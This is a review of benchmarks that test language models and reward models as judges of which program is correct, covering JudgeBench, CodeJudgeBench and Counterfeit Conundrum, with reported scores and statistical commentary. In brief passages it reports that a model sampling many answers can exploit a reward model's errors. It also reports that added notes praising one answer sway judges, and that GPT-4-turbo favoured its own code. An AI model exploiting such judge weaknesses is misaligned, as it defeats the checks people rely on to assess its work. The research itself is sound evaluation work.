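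### Preference Proxy Evaluations: many answers from one model

Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, tests reward models against two kinds of label. One part uses 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 chat models. The other uses answers that a program can check, including solutions to the MBPP+ problems.

For the checked part, four chat models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each wrote 32 answers per problem. The researchers dropped problems for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were correct. For each remaining problem, they drew five pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. As in RM-Bench, the models made the mistakes themselves.

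The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the correct answer. The chat models received a judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| | Kind of judge | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | reward model | 74 | 68 |
| Athene 70B | reward model | 68 | 79 |
| Athene 8B | reward model | 62 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat model | 58 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 | chat model | 54 | 86 |
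| GPT-4o mini | chat model | 54 | 81 |
| ArmoRM 8B | reward model | 54 | 71 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | reward model | 52 | 70 |
| Nemotron 340B | reward model | 49 | 65 |
| internLM2 7B | reward model | 44 | 73 |
| Verbosity baseline | trivial strategy | 31 | 50 |

The rule in the last row, which always picks the longer answer, was right only 31% of the time on code. If ties were rare, always picking the shorter answer would have been right about 69% of the time, better than every judge in the test except OffsetBias. A judge slightly biased towards long answers loses points here even if it can recognise some faults, so a score near 50% may hide some skill. A score near 69% may reflect little more than a bias towards short answers.

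OffsetBias probably did more than favour short answers, since it strongly preferred the more elaborate ones in RM-Bench's code part. Its accuracy on pairs in which the correct answer is longer would settle the question, but Frick and colleagues don't report that separately.

These scores are more precise than those of RM-Bench. The checked part has 2,555 problems in five domains, with at most 512 in each, so at least 507 are for code. If the code problems are independent, the standard error of each score is at most 2.2 points. The 20-point gap between OffsetBias and Claude 3.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

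In these results, a reward model's judging score depended little on its underlying model. OffsetBias, ArmoRM and Skywork all build on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1 models, which should write code about equally well, but the three reward models scored 74%, 54% and 52% respectively at judging code. OffsetBias's advantage on this test came from its further training, and nobody could have predicted it from Llama's code-generation score.

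The chat models don't follow the expected order either. Claude 3.5 did no better than GPT-4o mini on code, and both were behind Llama 3.1 70B. On maths, Claude was five points ahead of GPT-4o mini and 13 ahead of Llama. Answer length may have pulled all the chat models towards 50% on code. The short MBPP descriptions may also leave out details that the tests check, in which case reading carefully would not help. The prompt mattered much more for maths than for code. With AlpacaEval's prompt, Claude fell from 86% to 63% on maths but only from 54% to 52% on code.

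Five reward models appear in both this test and RM-Bench's code part. Nemotron 340B came first among them in RM-Bench but fourth here, while OffsetBias moved from fourth to first. The other three kept their places. The rank correlation is therefore only ρ = 0.1, so a good result on one set does little to predict a good result on the other, even though both use tests to decide which program is correct. None of the judges in either test is a thinking model, and all the scores date from 2024.

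### When more choice makes the result worse

Developers also use reward models to choose the best of several answers. Frick and colleagues simulated this by having each reward model select the answer it scored highest from K answers to the same problem, with K from 1 to 32. A perfect judge would do better as K grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain a correct answer. On MBPP+, many reward models chose worse answers once K became large.

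An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all answers are correct, but one in 20 is a wrong answer that the reward model scores above any correct one. A set of four answers will include at least one of these 19% of the time. A set of 32 will include one 81% of the time, so the reward model will pick a wrong answer at least that often. The same reward model might look quite good when tested on pairs, because most pairs would not contain one of these answers.

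Pairwise accuracy can therefore overstate how useful a reward model is for choosing among many programs. It can also overstate how useful the reward model is for training, because a chat model that tries many answers will eventually find one that scores higher than it deserves.

### What people prefer and what is correct

Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This is reasonable if the expert knows which answer is correct, but an ordinary voter may not know, especially when comparing long programs. The votes in their benchmark also cover many kinds of prompts, including 2,564 on maths and 4,583 that test whether a model follows instructions, so accuracy on the whole set is a weak measure of how well a model judges code.

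For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected votes specifically on code. On their website, a user enters a request and sees answers from two unnamed models, along with the running programs. The user can try a game or web page, edit the code and vote for one of the models, a tie or "both bad". To keep speed from influencing the vote, the site shows nothing until both programs have finished running.

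Over five months, the researchers gathered 14,123 conversations with ten models. They kept 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had been run. These votes became BigCodeReward, a benchmark that measures how well a judge's choices match people's votes, with and without the results of running the programs.

Most of the chat models that Zhuo and colleagues tested as judges matched the votes substantially better when they also received the results of running the code, such as screenshots. This is probably partly because the voters had also seen the programs running. Many requests were for web pages, games, diagrams or digital art, and a voter may prefer one web page to another because of its layout, which a judge given only the code has to infer. The improvement therefore shows that the results help a judge predict people's votes, but not how much they help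 it decide whether a program is correct.

Zhuo and colleagues also saw no obvious gap between proprietary and open models at judging code, although proprietary models were better at writing it. In the votes, OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest as writers, while the open Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B trailed. In a later automatic comparison, with a language model as the judge, GPT-5 led, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

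This could mean that the models' order differs between judging and writing. But noisy votes would also make judges look more alike than they are. Lambert and colleagues note that on some older sets of human preferences, disagreement between people limits accuracy to between 60% and 70%. Suppose voters choose the better of two programs 70% of the time. A judge that recognises the better program in 90% of pairs would then match the votes in

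0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of cases, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A judge that recognises it in 80% of pairs would match them in 62%. A ten-point difference in ability has shrunk to four points.

Voters can miss a fault even when they run the program. Suppose two web pages calculate the number of ways up a staircase, one with the correct formula and one with `(n + 1) // 2`. A user who tries three stairs sees the answer 2 on both pages and may vote for the faulty one because it looks nicer. A judge that receives screenshots of the same test may well make the same choice. BigCodeReward would count that choice as a success, while a benchmark that uses unit tests would count it as an error.

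## JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench: choosing the correct program of two

Reward models did poorly on pairs where the same model wrote both the working and the faulty program. JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench give such pairs mainly to chat models, which read both programs and name the better one. Both benchmarks take their code problems from LiveCodeBench and use its tests to decide which program is correct. JudgeBench, from 2024, has become too easy, but it compared how well the same models solve problems and judge solutions. CodeJudgeBench, from 2025, has many more pairs and covers a wider range of thinking models.

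### JudgeBench: 42 pairs about code

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each of the rest. This gave 350 pairs across four subjects. Only 42 of them are on code, so an accuracy of 60% on code has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points.

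Each judge sees a pair in both orders and has to choose the correct program both times. (One correct choice and one tie also count.) A judge that changes its choice when the order changes gets nothing, whereas CodeJudgeBench would give it half a point. Judges that ignore the code therefore score differently on the two benchmarks:

| | JudgeBench | CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each verdict | 25% | 50% |
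| Always choose the first program | 0% | 50% |
| Prefer one program for an irrelevant reason, in either order | 50% | 50% |

Tan and colleagues compare every judge with 50%, which is the right baseline only for a judge whose choices don't depend on the order of the answers. Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts across all subjects and scored 7.43%. Averaging over the two orders would have given it a score of around 50%.

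These are the results on code:

| | Correct pairs (of 42) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 42 | 100% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 39 | 92.86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39 | 92.86% |
| o1-preview | 36 | 85.71% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 35 | 83.33% |
| o1-mini | 33 | 78.57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 | 64.29% |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 59.52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 52.38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21 | 50.00% |
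| GPT-4o mini | 19 | 45.24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 33.33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 26.19% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9 | 21.43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 21.43% |

The six best results all come from thinking models, and o3-mini judged more pairs correctly the longer it was allowed to think. The three lowest-scoring models did about as well as random guessing.

Tan and colleagues also tested five reward models. Four of them got exactly 21 of the 42 code pairs right, and the fifth got 23. Reward models have no position bias, so they would get half the pairs right by chance. Across all subjects, the best reward model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but none of the five showed any clear ability to judge the code.

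### The same models as solvers and as judges

Tan and colleagues then had four of the models solve the problems themselves. The last column shows the upper limit on each judge's accuracy when every verdict is counted separately. A judge's accuracy equals this limit if it never chose the wrong program in both orders.

| | Solved | Judged correctly in both orders | Upper limit per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
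| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.10% | 64.29% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.81% | 59.52% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.67% | 50.00% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.29% | 26.19% | 63.1% |

All four models solved more coding problems than they judged correctly. In maths, they were usually better at judging than at solving, so Tan and colleagues suggest that code is harder to evaluate, while logical errors in maths are easier to spot.

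Part of the gap on code comes from the scoring, since a solver has to succeed once and a judge twice. If each verdict is counted separately, GPT-4o and Llama may have judged more accurately than they solved. But counting this way favors the judges, because guessing gets half the verdicts right. The scoring is least able to explain the gap for Gemini, which solved 27 of the 42 problems but judged about as well as a coin toss.

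The four models rank in the same order in both columns, so ρ = 1. Two rankings of four models would match by chance once in 24 times, and Claude and GPT-4o differ by only two correctly judged pairs. Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge a pair is "highly correlated" with the ability to solve the problem. The ranking of these four models is consistent with that conclusion, but the totals don't show whether a model judged more accurately on the problems it had solved.

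The prompt's instruction to write an answer before judging made little difference to GPT-4o on code, though it could make judging depend on the ability to write code. GPT-4o got 25 pairs right with this prompt and 26 with a simpler one that asked only for a verdict. On maths, its accuracy was 75.00% with the longer prompt and 66.07% with the simpler one.

### How CodeJudgeBench makes its pairs

Jiang and colleagues started from 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, published between May 2023 and April 2025, and built 5,352 pairs for three tasks:

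| Task | What the judge receives | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | the problem and two programs | 2,103 |
| Code repair | the problem, a faulty program, its error message and two attempted repairs | 2,409 |
| Test generation | the problem and two tests, each an input with an expected output | 840 |

Seven models wrote the programs for the code-generation task, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and Qwen3-235B. Three of the seven also wrote the repairs and tests. As in JudgeBench, a problem yields a pair only if a model's attempts include both a success and a failure. Stronger models fail less often, so they contribute fewer pairs, and probably on harder problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 256 of the code-generation pairs, compared with 430 from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

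The judge gets more help in the repair task because the error message comes from a test that the original program failed. The judge can trace both repairs on that test's input.

In test generation there is no program to assess, so the task is closer to solving two small exercises by hand than to judging code. For the staircase problem, a judge might have to choose between a test that expects 3 for N = 4 and one that expects 4 for N = 5. It has to work out that five stairs also allow only three ways, so the second test is wrong.

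### The scores

The table shows 15 of the 26 judges. Each accuracy is the average over the two orders.

| | Thinking model | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 81.98 | 84.93 | 79.46 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.15 | 83.33 | 77.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 77.15 | 77.00 | 69.82 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.89 | 78.21 | 74.11 |
| Claude 4 Opus | yes | 75.89 | 81.40 | 71.79 |
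| Qwen3-32B | yes | 74.89 | 75.05 | 67.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 72.40 | 73.64 | 67.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.23 | 71.52 | 54.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 66.33 | 70.94 | 65.65 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | no | 59.46 | 59.30 | 49.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 58.87 | 61.25 | 51.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.32 | 65.90 | 53.15 |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57.42 | 59.92 | 51.73 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | no | 53.97 | 45.62 | 59.17 |
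| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 53.21 | 57.87 | 53.33 |

The standard error on code generation is about one point, or a little more because several pairs can share a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Claude 4 Sonnet is therefore probably real, but the order of Gemini 2.5 Flash and QwQ could easily be reversed.

The clearest difference among the judges is between thinking models and the rest. On code generation, all 17 thinking models scored above 64%, and the other nine judges all scored below 60%. Qwen3-8B, a thinking model, beat Skywork-Critic-70B and Self-Taught-70B, which were trained specifically as judges and have almost nine times as many parameters. QwQ, another thinking model, scored 18 points higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model of the same size from the same developer that specialises in writing code. These results don't show that judging code is a separate skill from writing it,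 because thinking models tend to write better code as well.

Model size mattered less. Qwen3's score rose by less than four points from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and Claude 4 Opus scored three points below the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet.

AceCodeRM-7B is a reward model trained on pairs of good and bad programs written by GPT-4o. It scored the correct repair higher in only 37.40% of the easiest repair pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. Some feature of the failed repairs must have raised their scores.

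### Four models trained from one base

Comparing models from different developers can't show which part of their training made them better judges. Four of the 26 models come closer to a controlled experiment. One is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger model R1. Three other teams made the rest by training it further for different purposes. The pointwise column counts a tie between two marks as half a point.

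| | Further training | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Pointwise marks, code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | none | 64.15 | 69.03 | 60.95 | 54.1 |
| DeepCoder-14B | writing code | 65.93 | 68.47 | 63.51 | 55.2 |
| AceReason-14B | maths, then code | 72.90 | 74.16 | 74.76 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-14B | judging | 65.48 | 67.79 | 55.95 | – |

DeepCoder, which was trained to write code, scored 1.8 points higher than its base model at judging code generation. The standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points if the two models' results are unrelated, and somewhat less if the same pairs are hard for both, so the gain may be due to chance. Most of the gain came from pairs that are easy for strong judges, where accuracy rose from 86.96% to 92.44%. On repair, DeepCoder did slightly worse than the base model.

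AceReason gained 8.8 points, about six standard errors, and its lead holds in every column. Its developers trained it first on only maths problems and then on only code problems, so we can't tell from the final scores which stage helped. Since training on code helped DeepCoder so little, the maths may have helped AceReason a good deal. But the two teams also used different problems and methods, and perhaps very different amounts of training.

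These gains cannot be fully compared with gains in writing, because Jiang and colleagues did not measure how well the four models write code. They say only that DeepCoder is comparable to OpenAI's o3-mini on LiveCodeBench. If so, DeepCoder became good at writing code for its size, while its judging hardly changed. Without the base model's score for writing code, we cannot tell how large a gain in writing failed to carry over to judging.

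Training a model to judge didn't help either. RM-R1-14B was about level with the base model on code generation and five points worse on test generation. The 32-billion-parameter version scored below its own base model on all three tasks. Jiang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too little code, since data for judges mostly reflects general human preferences. (They also gave RM-R1 its developers' own prompt, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.)

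The Skywork critics in JudgeBench show a similar pattern. Training the 8B critic as a judge raised its overall accuracy by more than 12 points over the Llama model it was built on, but each model got 14 of the 42 code pairs right. The 70B critic got 20 right and its base model got 22. *JURIST* (2026) addresses the suspected lack of code in such training by training small judges on programming problems with candidate solutions and rewarding them for choosing correctly.

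### Why hard pairs score below 50%

Jiang and colleagues divide each task's pairs into easy, medium and hard, counting a pair as hard if few of the strongest judges got it right. On the hard code-generation pairs, Qwen3-14B scored 43.49% and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 36.55%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. These low scores partly follow from how the levels are defined, so they are not clear evidence that the judges are systematically wrong.

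Suppose six judges each choose by coin toss on every pair, and a pair counts as hard if at most two of them choose correctly. About 34% of the pairs will be hard, and the judges' average accuracy on them will be 27%. If the same judges tossed again, they would score 50% on those pairs.

This effect can't explain all of the low scores. Seven chat models without thinking scored between 42% and 46% on the hard pairs, and such weak judges are unlikely to have helped define the levels. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 43.37% on 829 pairs, which is too far below 50% to be plausibly due to chance. Something about these pairs leads very different judges to the same wrong choice. The faulty program may look more convincing than the working one, or the label may be wrong. A mislabelled pair is likely to be rated hard, because good judges keep choosing the program labelled wrong.

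Scores by level are therefore useful for comparing judges on the same pairs, but a judge's accuracy on hard pairs is weak evidence of how well it would judge difficult code in general.

### What the order of the programs changes

Moving the correct program from one position to the other changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second program on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better on code generation when the correct program came first, and on repair when it came second. Order had the least effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the most accurate judge.

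A 14-point gap in accuracy between the two orders means that the judge's verdict changed with the order on at least 14% of the pairs. A judge with 70% accuracy in one order and 84% in the other scores 77% on CodeJudgeBench. Under JudgeBench's rule it would score at most 70%, and less if it got some pairs right only in the weaker order.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, reran CodeJudgeBench with two small Qwen models and a GPT model. Their results for Qwen3-4B on code generation show where the order matters most:

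| | Correct program first | Correct program second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 91.23 | 91.80 | 0.6 |
| Medium pairs | 70.29 | 77.99 | 7.7 |
| Hard pairs | 39.89 | 52.12 | 12.2 |
| All pairs | 67.50 | 75.41 | 7.9 |

The order of the two programs hardly affects the model's choice when the faults are easy to see. When the model can't find the fault, it seems to choose by position. If position decides only the cases where the model would otherwise guess, the average over both orders is still a fair measure of how often it identifies the correct program.

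The size of the effect is less certain, because one of the Qwen set-ups gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of the inputs. The overall accuracies for Qwen3-4B are higher than the three levels would produce at their full size (65.2 and 72.4), so they probably leave out many hard pairs that the model failed to answer. The model may also have answered different pairs in the two orders.

One sentence in the prompt can have a similar effect. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard left the programs unchanged but added a note saying that the first answer came with detailed step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-4B's accuracy then rose from 67.50% to 74.43% when the first program was correct and fell from 75.41% to 69.80% when the second was. Such notes also affected the GPT model. On test generation, with the correct test first, its accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when a note praised that answer's formatting and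 "engaging trivia".

### Whose code the judge reads

Jiang and colleagues also compared judges on programs by three writers. The table shows some of the results when the judge saw the code and its comments but not the surrounding text.

| Judge | Code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Code by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Code by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.46 | 82.79 | 72.85 |
| QwQ-32B | 88.15 | 72.33 | 61.33 |
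| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.38 | 66.16 | 61.33 |
| RM-R1-32B | 73.08 | 62.91 | 58.98 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 57.69 | 62.56 | 57.03 |
| Average of 12 judges | 79.49 | 69.34 | 62.11 |

CodeJudgeBench argues that a judge should do equally well on every writer's code, since correctness is objective, and suggests that coding style or formatting may influence the verdicts. Most of the difference has a simpler explanation. Each writer's pairs come from problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro those are probably the harder ones. Its mistakes may also be subtler. Gemini 2.5 Pro was least accurate when judging its own code, but most of the other judges were also least accurate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, so this isn't evidence that it is especially bad at spotting its own errors.

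Changes in the judges' ranking are harder to attribute to difficulty alone. QwQ was 15 points ahead of RM-R1-32B on Claude's code but only two points ahead on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A benchmark with code from a different mix of models could therefore rank the same judges differently. In JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy over all subjects fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's answers to 44.8% on its own answers, where it ranked behind GPT-4o.

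Most judges also rely on the text that accompanies the code. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs, average accuracy was 60.79% without comments, 62.11% with comments and 65.38% when the judge saw the whole answer, including explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception as a judge, scoring three points lower with the whole answer than with the code alone. Jiang and colleagues recommend showing the whole answer, which is sensible when the goal is the best verdict. But the extra text makes it harder to measure how well a judge understands programs, because an explanation may hint at how confident the model that wrote the program was.

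### Pairwise choices and marks from one to five

Jiang and colleagues also asked three of the four models that share a base to score programs one at a time instead of comparing two. These three ranked in the same order under both methods, but some other judges changed places. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B chose the correct program in 67.05% of direct comparisons. When it scored programs separately, it gave the correct one the higher score in only 21.07% of pairs and the faulty one the higher score in 31.45%. The rest were ties.

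Ten judges have results in both formats on code generation. With ties counted as half a point, the squared rank differences add up to 46, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 46 / (10 × 99) = 0.72

The same models therefore rank somewhat differently as judges of almost the same material when only the form of the question changes. Comparisons between judging and writing have to allow for this, because there is little reason to expect a ranking by judging to match a ranking by writing more closely than two rankings by judging match each other.

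### Choosing among five programs

A developer may have a model write several programs and let a judge pick one. Jiang and colleagues tested this by taking five programs per problem and comparing every correct one with every faulty one. A judge succeeds only if it prefers the correct program in every comparison. If it is right in 80% of comparisons and its errors are independent, it succeeds in 80% of cases with one faulty program but in only 41% with four.

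| | Pairwise accuracy, code generation | Best of five, code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Best of five, code by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.98 | 81.92 | 42.46 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.15 | 73.46 | 44.31 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.89 | 73.68 | 37.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 72.90 | 61.10 | 29.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.40 | 65.22 | 37.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.33 | 46.00 | 29.85 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 65.93 | 49.43 | 21.54 |
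| RM-R1-32B | 65.76 | 51.03 | 39.38 |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.48 | 52.63 | 32.31 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.15 | 52.17 | 26.15 |

No judge reached 50% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs. A judge fails on a correct program if it ranks even one faulty program above it, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a developer would usually end up with a faulty program. For 158 of the 256 problems, four of Gemini's five programs worked, and picking one at random would have produced a working program more than 60% of the time.

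Jiang and colleagues say that the ranking of the judges is consistent with the pairwise results. Across the 17 judges they tested, the two agree closely for Claude's code (ρ = 0.93) and less closely for Gemini's (ρ = 0.69). RM-R1-32B ranks 15th in pairwise accuracy but fourth when it chooses among Gemini's programs.

AceReason and Qwen3-14B had almost the same pairwise accuracy, but AceReason did clearly worse here. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its stronger position bias, which shows up in a long series of comparisons but is hidden when accuracy is averaged over two orders. DeepCoder scored below the base model on both writers' code, by three and five points. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but they are no evidence that training in writing code made it better at choosing code. RM-R1-14B, which had seemed no better than the base model, scored six points above it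 on Gemini's programs and level with it on Claude's.

### Newer work

Jiang and colleagues published CodeJudgeBench at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. This version still tests 26 judges, and there seem to be no published results for the leading models of 2026. Such results would have to be read with some caution, because the problems and pairs have been public for more than a year and may be in the models' training data.

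Pairs also let a judge, however strong the model, choose the working program without finding the fault in the other. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) evaluates judges that must support a rejection with an input on which the program fails, such as N = 2 for the faulty staircase program. Guessing rarely produces such an input, and running the program on it can confirm the failure.

One of the sets used there, UOJ-Bench, has 1,525 faulty contest submissions, 1,046 of which had passed the standard tests before another user found an input that made them fail. Since every program is faulty, a judge that rejected everything would always be right. *Beyond the Verdict* therefore adds USACO-Judge, a set of accepted and rejected programs from the USA Computing Olympiad, to check that judges also recognise correct code.

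## Solving a problem and judging code for it: the same model on the same problems

The totals from CodeJudge-Eval and JudgeBench don't show whether being able to solve a problem helps a model judge other code for it. Three studies come closer by looking at what the same models do with the same problems. All three are somewhat dated, since none tested a model newer than early 2025.

### Wrong programs that look right

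*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies "counterfeits", wrong programs that a model readily writes and that pass a weak check. In one example, a function should return the second-smallest number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. The counterfeit sorts the list and returns the second entry. This works for `[2, 1, 3]`, but for `[1, 1]` it returns 1 instead of `None`.

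Three families of open models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder) wrote the programs, with up to 200 attempts per problem. The weak check depended on where the problem came from:

| Source | Kind of problem | A wrong program counts as a counterfeit if it |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | short Python exercises | passes at least 10% of an extended set of tests |
| LeetCode | job-interview exercises | finishes without a crash or timeout |
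| ODEX | tasks that use Python libraries | parses as Python and has under 500 characters |

For each problem and writer, the researchers kept five correct programs and five counterfeits, and dropped problems with too few of either. This gave 12 sets of 360 to 1,190 programs each, on which guessing scores 50%. Each writer had therefore solved every problem in its set at least five times and failed it at least five times.

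CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% of the programs correctly, and GPT-4 about 80%. The first three did much better on correct programs than on counterfeits. If a judge accepts a share c of the correct programs and a share w of the counterfeits, its accuracy on a balanced set is

accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2

A judge with 60% accuracy accepts correct programs at a rate only 20 percentage points higher than counterfeits. If it is also more accurate on correct programs than on counterfeits, it must have accepted between 40% and 80% of the counterfeits. GPT-4 did not lean towards accepting programs, so it must have accepted about 20% of the counterfeits.

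Gu and colleagues also gave the models a program and an input, without the problem description, and asked what the program would return. The models did worst on inputs where a counterfeit returns the wrong output. All except GPT-4 often predicted the output of a correct program, sometimes more often than the actual output. For the staircase candidate `(n + 1) // 2`, this mistake would be predicting 2 for N = 2, when the program returns 1.

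GPT-4 occasionally made this mistake too. One program for checking whether brackets match starts by returning `False` if the text contains a closing bracket. GPT-4 reasoned that this line did not apply to `()` because the closing bracket came after the opening one. A judge that reads code for what it is meant to do, instead of what it does, will approve a faulty program.

Finally, the models made 50 attempts to repair each counterfeit, told only that the program had failed. Writing a new program usually succeeded more often than repairing the old one. Repair compared best for DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, where it did better on only 35 of 81 problems.

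### Verdicts were no better on easier problems

Gu and colleagues then sorted the problems by how often the judge itself solved them. If solving helps with judging, accuracy should rise with this pass rate. Suppose a judge tries once to solve the problem, judges correctly if it succeeds, and guesses if it fails. With a pass rate of p, its expected accuracy is

p + (1 − p) / 2

which is 60% for a problem it solves 20% of the time and 90% for one it solves 80% of the time. The real judges showed no such rise. Their accuracy was largely unrelated to the pass rate, whichever source the problems came from.

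The real judges' overall accuracy was also lower than the imagined judge's would be. On the problems in their own HumanEval sets, CodeLlama 34B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B had average pass rates of 42% and 45%, so the imagined judge would score 71% and 73%, but both models scored about 60%. They evidently made little use of their ability to solve a problem when they judged code for it.

One reason for caution is that a judge scoring close to 50% leaves little room for a correlation with anything. GPT-4's scores were further from 50%, but the researchers tested it on only some of the sets. With ten programs per problem, accuracy on a single problem also has a standard error of about 15 points, which weakens correlations across problems. Averages over groups of problems are much more precise, but they showed no trend either. As in CodeJudge-Eval, wrong programs for easy problems may also contain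 subtler faults, which could hide a benefit from being able to solve the problem.

In one example of this inconsistency, a function should check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The counterfeit only compares the number of opening and closing brackets, so it accepts `><`. GPT-3.5 judged this program correct because the counts matched. But when GPT-3.5 was asked to write the function itself, its answer correctly reflected that the closing bracket has to come after the opening one.

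In other cases, the judge found the fault and excused it. GPT-4 noticed that a program for counting consonants overlooked capital letters, then assumed that capitals did not matter and called the program correct. A better understanding of the code would not have prevented this error, because GPT-4 applied the description too loosely. Some descriptions in HumanEval are vague, so Gu and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the original tests and at least 95% of the extended ones. A judge that rejected such a program because of a rare failure was marked wrong.

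The models judged their own counterfeits about as well as those of other models, and counterfeits by stronger models were no harder to judge than those by weaker ones. In CodeJudgeBench, by contrast, accuracy depended strongly on which model had written the code. The judges in the earlier study may have been too weak to show such differences. GPT-4 never judged its own code there, so the results don't show whether a stronger judge has trouble with its own mistakes.

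### Eight models judging one another's functions

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* used CoderEval, a set of programming problems in Java and Python. The researchers removed 59 problems where the reference solution failed its own tests and 27 others where an empty or dummy function passed. Eight models wrote functions for the remaining 184 Java and 190 Python problems, then judged all of these functions along with the human-written originals.

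The study measures agreement between verdicts and test results with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what one would expect if the verdicts were unrelated to the test results but "correct" was equally common in each. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. These are the results for GPT-4-turbo, the best judge:

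| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct functions accepted | 72% | 46% |
| Wrong functions accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Average accuracy over the two classes | 61% | 55.5% |
| κ | 0.21 | 0.10 |

GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions and rejected more than half of the correct Python ones. Small models accepted most functions, whether correct or wrong. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, for example, accepted 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the wrong ones.

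Many functions in CoderEval call code that the judge can't see, which might explain the poor results. The researchers repeated the analysis with the 80 Java and 58 Python functions that depend only on the standard library. They report that their findings did not change, and conclude that missing context is not a major factor. Their manual review of 15 wrongly accepted functions per judge makes this less certain. They attributed 37% of these errors to a missed fault, 32% to missing context and 27% to ambiguous requirements, so more than half involved information that the judge lacked. When judges wrongly rejected a function, the most common reason, at 33%, was an invented problem, such as a faulty statement that did not appear in the code.

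Among the five more reliable judges, only GPT-4-turbo favoured its own code. It approved more of its own Java functions than passed the tests, by a margin of 41% of the total, so at least 41% of them failed the tests but were still approved. For functions by the other seven models, the margin was between 19% and 35%. The researchers nevertheless rate the effect size as negligible in their statistical test, which compares the raw verdicts.

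*Coding Triangle* (2025) found a similar weakness in judging tests. When models judged tests they had written, most of their errors were accepting wrong tests. QwQ-32B judged up to 90% of the official tests correctly, but all the official tests were right, so always answering "correct" would have scored 100%.

All eight judges in the CoderEval study also appeared to underrate human code, perhaps, the researchers suggest, because it looks less natural to a model. But every human function passes its tests by construction, so the only mistake a judge can make is to underrate it. Comparing how often a judge rejects correct functions is fairer. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions and 28% of all correct Java functions, so it rejected human code more often than correct code by models. The difference may come from the problems, because the human functions cover every problem,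 while correct functions by models exist only for problems that at least one model solved. If that is the cause, the judge did better on code for problems that models can solve.

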